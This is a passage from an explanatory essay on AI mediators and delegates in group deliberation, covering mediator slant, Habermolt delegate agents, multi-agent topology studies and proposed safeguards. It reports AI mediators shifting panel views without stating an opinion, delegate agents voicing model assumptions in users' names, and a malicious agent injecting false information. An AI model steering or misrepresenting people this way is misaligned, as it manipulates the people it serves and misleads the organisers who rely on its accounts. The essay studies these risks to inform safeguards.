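Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly person $i$ holds to their starting view, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of attention they give to person $j$. The part in square brackets is $j$'s view as person $i$ hears it, after the AI has moved it a fraction $1-m$ of the way towards $\nu$, the position that the AI treats as neutral.

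Suppose the five people who rated caution at 90, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give one another equal attention and keep a fifth of their weight on their starting ratings. If they hear one another accurately, their mean stays at 46. If an AI shifts the rating each message conveys a tenth of the way toward 80, the mean rises to 52.1 after three rounds and eventually to 55.7. The AI's influence weight is 29 percent, twice that of any of the five, although it never states an opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare such an AI to an invisible neighbour whom everybody hears.

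In the guessing experiments by Agranov and colleagues, a hub with no information of its own helped the group. An AI mediator looks like that kind of hub because it has no vote and no personal experience of the issue, but a consistent slant would make it influence the panel like a member who never changes their mind. The evidence of slant comes from social media posts that an AI was asked to "improve", and that request may itself encourage stronger language, so the size of the effect in panel summaries is unknown.

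Some AI systems talk to participants privately before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on an issue with an AI's guidance moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.30 and 0.24 in two other groups. The change might come from careful thought or from steering by the AI, and an organiser can't tell which from the size of the shift.

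### Small groups linked by AI

An AI can instead carry material between small groups, which lets people talk to one another directly. In a conversation network, organisers record small-group discussions and play excerpts to other groups. People at other tables could then hear the locksmith in her own voice, although somebody still has to choose the excerpt.

The company Unanimous AI sells a faster version, in which AI agents link live chat rooms. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023) describes a design in which 400 people could talk in 80 rooms of five. An AI observer in each room regularly passes that room's distinctive points to other rooms. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes a later version in which any room can send material to any other, and matchmaking software decides where it goes.

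The pattern of links greatly affects how fast a remark spreads. If the 80 rooms form a ring and pass points only to their neighbours, the locksmith's remark needs 40 steps to reach everyone. If each room that has heard it can pass it to one new room at every step, it needs only seven. Both figures assume that the AI keeps choosing her remark. The matchmaking software controls what each room hears, so it belongs on the map as a hub when judging capture, even though the rooms look like a decentralized network.

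The evidence that the system improves decisions comes mainly from the vendor. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of 25 to 30 people who chose players for a fantasy football contest over eleven weeks. The linked groups did better than 66 percent of people who filled in a survey alone. That comparison can't show what the AI links added, because the average of a crowd's separate answers also tends to beat most of its members. Unlike the lock question, football picks also get a score at the end of the week.

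Links between rooms also make the groups less independent. If an AI has carried the same argument into 80 rooms, similar conclusions from those rooms are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

### Habermolt and delegates

A delegate goes further than a mediator by taking part on a person's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It regularly checks the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.

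Every agent can read every opinion, so all the agents are equally connected, but they don't converse. The user may not know that the deliberation is happening. By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

The agents' opinions were very similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The opinions of agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar as those written from memory (0.747).

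Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions reflected the models' own assumptions about a topic rather than what the agents knew about their users. Storing more about each user doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this, since agents with longer profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions. The comparison with topic interviews rests on only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. But if the explanation is right, counting delegates as separate voices is a serious mistake, because a bias they all share doesn't cancel out however many of them there are, as with the panelists who had all read the same alarming article.

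The order in which statements arrive may also matter. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents rarely reconsidered. Whatever its content, a late statement would then lose to any statement that most early agents had ranked in their top half.

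Users could correct all of this, but only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one, despite weekly emails from the site about an action that might misrepresent them. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's stored profile affected future discussions but did not change the opinions it had already submitted.

The researchers also used two AI judges to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. They conclude that statements which represent the agents well tend to be vague, while specific ones lose support. The voting system in use on the site was rated the most representative, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges differed widely on how much representation is lost by being specific.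 One preferred the specific statement to a plain summary in 26 percent of clear comparisons, and the other in 87 percent. The researchers did not ask the users which statement they recognised as their own.

Even a delegate that represents its user perfectly would leave out part of a panel's purpose, which is for members to learn from one another. If the locksmith's agent explains how burglars work, the other nineteen agents may take it into account, but their users will not learn this unless they read the discussion.

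### Communication topology among AI agents

If delegates talk to one another, experiments on AI agents become direct evidence about how a panel might behave. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about a dispute and different starting positions, then let them discuss it for three rounds. The agents either all heard one another or passed messages along a branching tree or a chain. The table covers 710 everyday moral disputes and shows roughly what share of the important facts at least one agent still mentioned at the end.

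| Model | Everyone hears everyone | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |

Fully connecting the agents preserved more facts with GPT-4.1, an older model, and made almost no difference with the other two. The choice of model mattered far more than the topology. On questions drawn from the news, GPT-4.1 lost as much as 72 percent of the important facts. The measure counts only the facts agents state, not those they could recall if asked, so they may have left some out for brevity. But a panelist who reads only the final round would miss those facts either way.

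The agents' positions converged as facts dropped out of the discussion, and Wan and colleagues found that the final positions still reflected the underlying model's prior leanings. A single malicious agent could also introduce false information into the discussion. In a panel of delegates, such convergence may reflect the model's leanings more than the users' views.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, varied who could hear whom and, separately, which agents had high status. On problems with correct answers, groups became more accurate when the most competent agents had the most influence. When less competent agents had the most influence, repeated discussion made the group less accurate and could eliminate useful disagreement. Agents gave extra weight to high-status sources especially when the evidence from those sources was weak or wrong. A rule that limited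 an agent's revisions when the evidence contradicted an influential source recovered much of the lost accuracy. Values questions have no test of competence on which to base status, so equal status is probably the safer default.

Influence can become concentrated even where nobody assigns it. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 93.5 percent of posts got no reply, and the discussions that did develop were mostly star-shaped, with a few agents at the centre. On a scale from 0 to 1, inequality in connections was 0.863, compared with 0.371 for people meeting face to face at a conference. The gap may partly reflect the difference between online and in-person interaction. Many accounts also looked like coordinated puppets, but inequality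 was still high (0.781) after the researchers removed those accounts.

Lu and colleagues ran simulations with fixed rules to compare agents who interact in pairs with agents who follow the majority in groups of three. When 5 percent of agents started with a new norm, it spread to about 91 percent of the population through pairs but stayed below 2 percent in the groups of three. At 15 percent, it spread to nearly everyone in the groups of three too. The researchers regard resistance to new norms as an obstacle to collective behaviour, but it could be an advantage for a panel worried about capture by a small committed faction.

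These findings are weak evidence about panels of people. Agents built on similar models share more assumptions than a locksmith and a burglary victim do, and they have nothing at stake in the answer. In the colour games, well-connected minorities won among students and lost among AI agents. When Lu and colleagues placed 22 models in the same conditions, the share of agents adopting a norm ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. An organiser has no good way of knowing which of those models, if any, behaves like the public.

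### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Letting people object to a draft has the best support. In the experiment with 245 people, groups preferred revisions that used participants' critiques to revisions that ignored them. The experiment measured approval but didn't test whether people whom the draft had misrepresented got a correction. How the organiser lets people object also seems to matter. The Habermas Machine made criticism a step for everyone, while Habermolt left it to users to come back and edit, and over 90 percent never did.

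The Habermas Machine experiments included private final votes but no comparison with public ones. The private votes still revealed disagreement that a reader might not have guessed from the winning statements alone. In the set of groups where unanimity rose to 38.6 percent, most groups still had members who didn't side with the majority after the discussion. A panel that uses delegates would need its human members to cast these votes, since an agent's vote could repeat the agent's own mistake.

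### Safeguards that remain proposals

An AI mediator could show where each part of its summary came from. Zaghouani proposes linking every clause to the contributions behind it, so that a panelist who reads "some safety concerns" can open what the burglary victims wrote. Similar wording doesn't prove that a contribution influenced the text, so the software would also regenerate the clause without that contribution and compare the two versions. This would roughly estimate each person's influence on the summary, which no organiser can get from a human facilitator. Each participant could challenge up to three clauses per round, with more allowed for people whose group the summary underrepresents, and the final text would need the participants' approval. Zaghouani presents all of this as a design for others to test.

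The findings of Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that using several mediators would protect a panel from one model's bias less than one might hope. If models from different companies lean the same way, their summaries may all contain the same slant. Their agreement could also put pressure on panelists. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which the division of opinion among several AI agents affected how far people changed their views.

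Adding a human mediator would bring more variety than adding another model. The first Habermas Machine experiment did this on a small scale. Participants ranked a person's statement alongside the machine's, so they didn't have to accept either as the only account of what they had said. They chose the person's statement 44 percent of the time.
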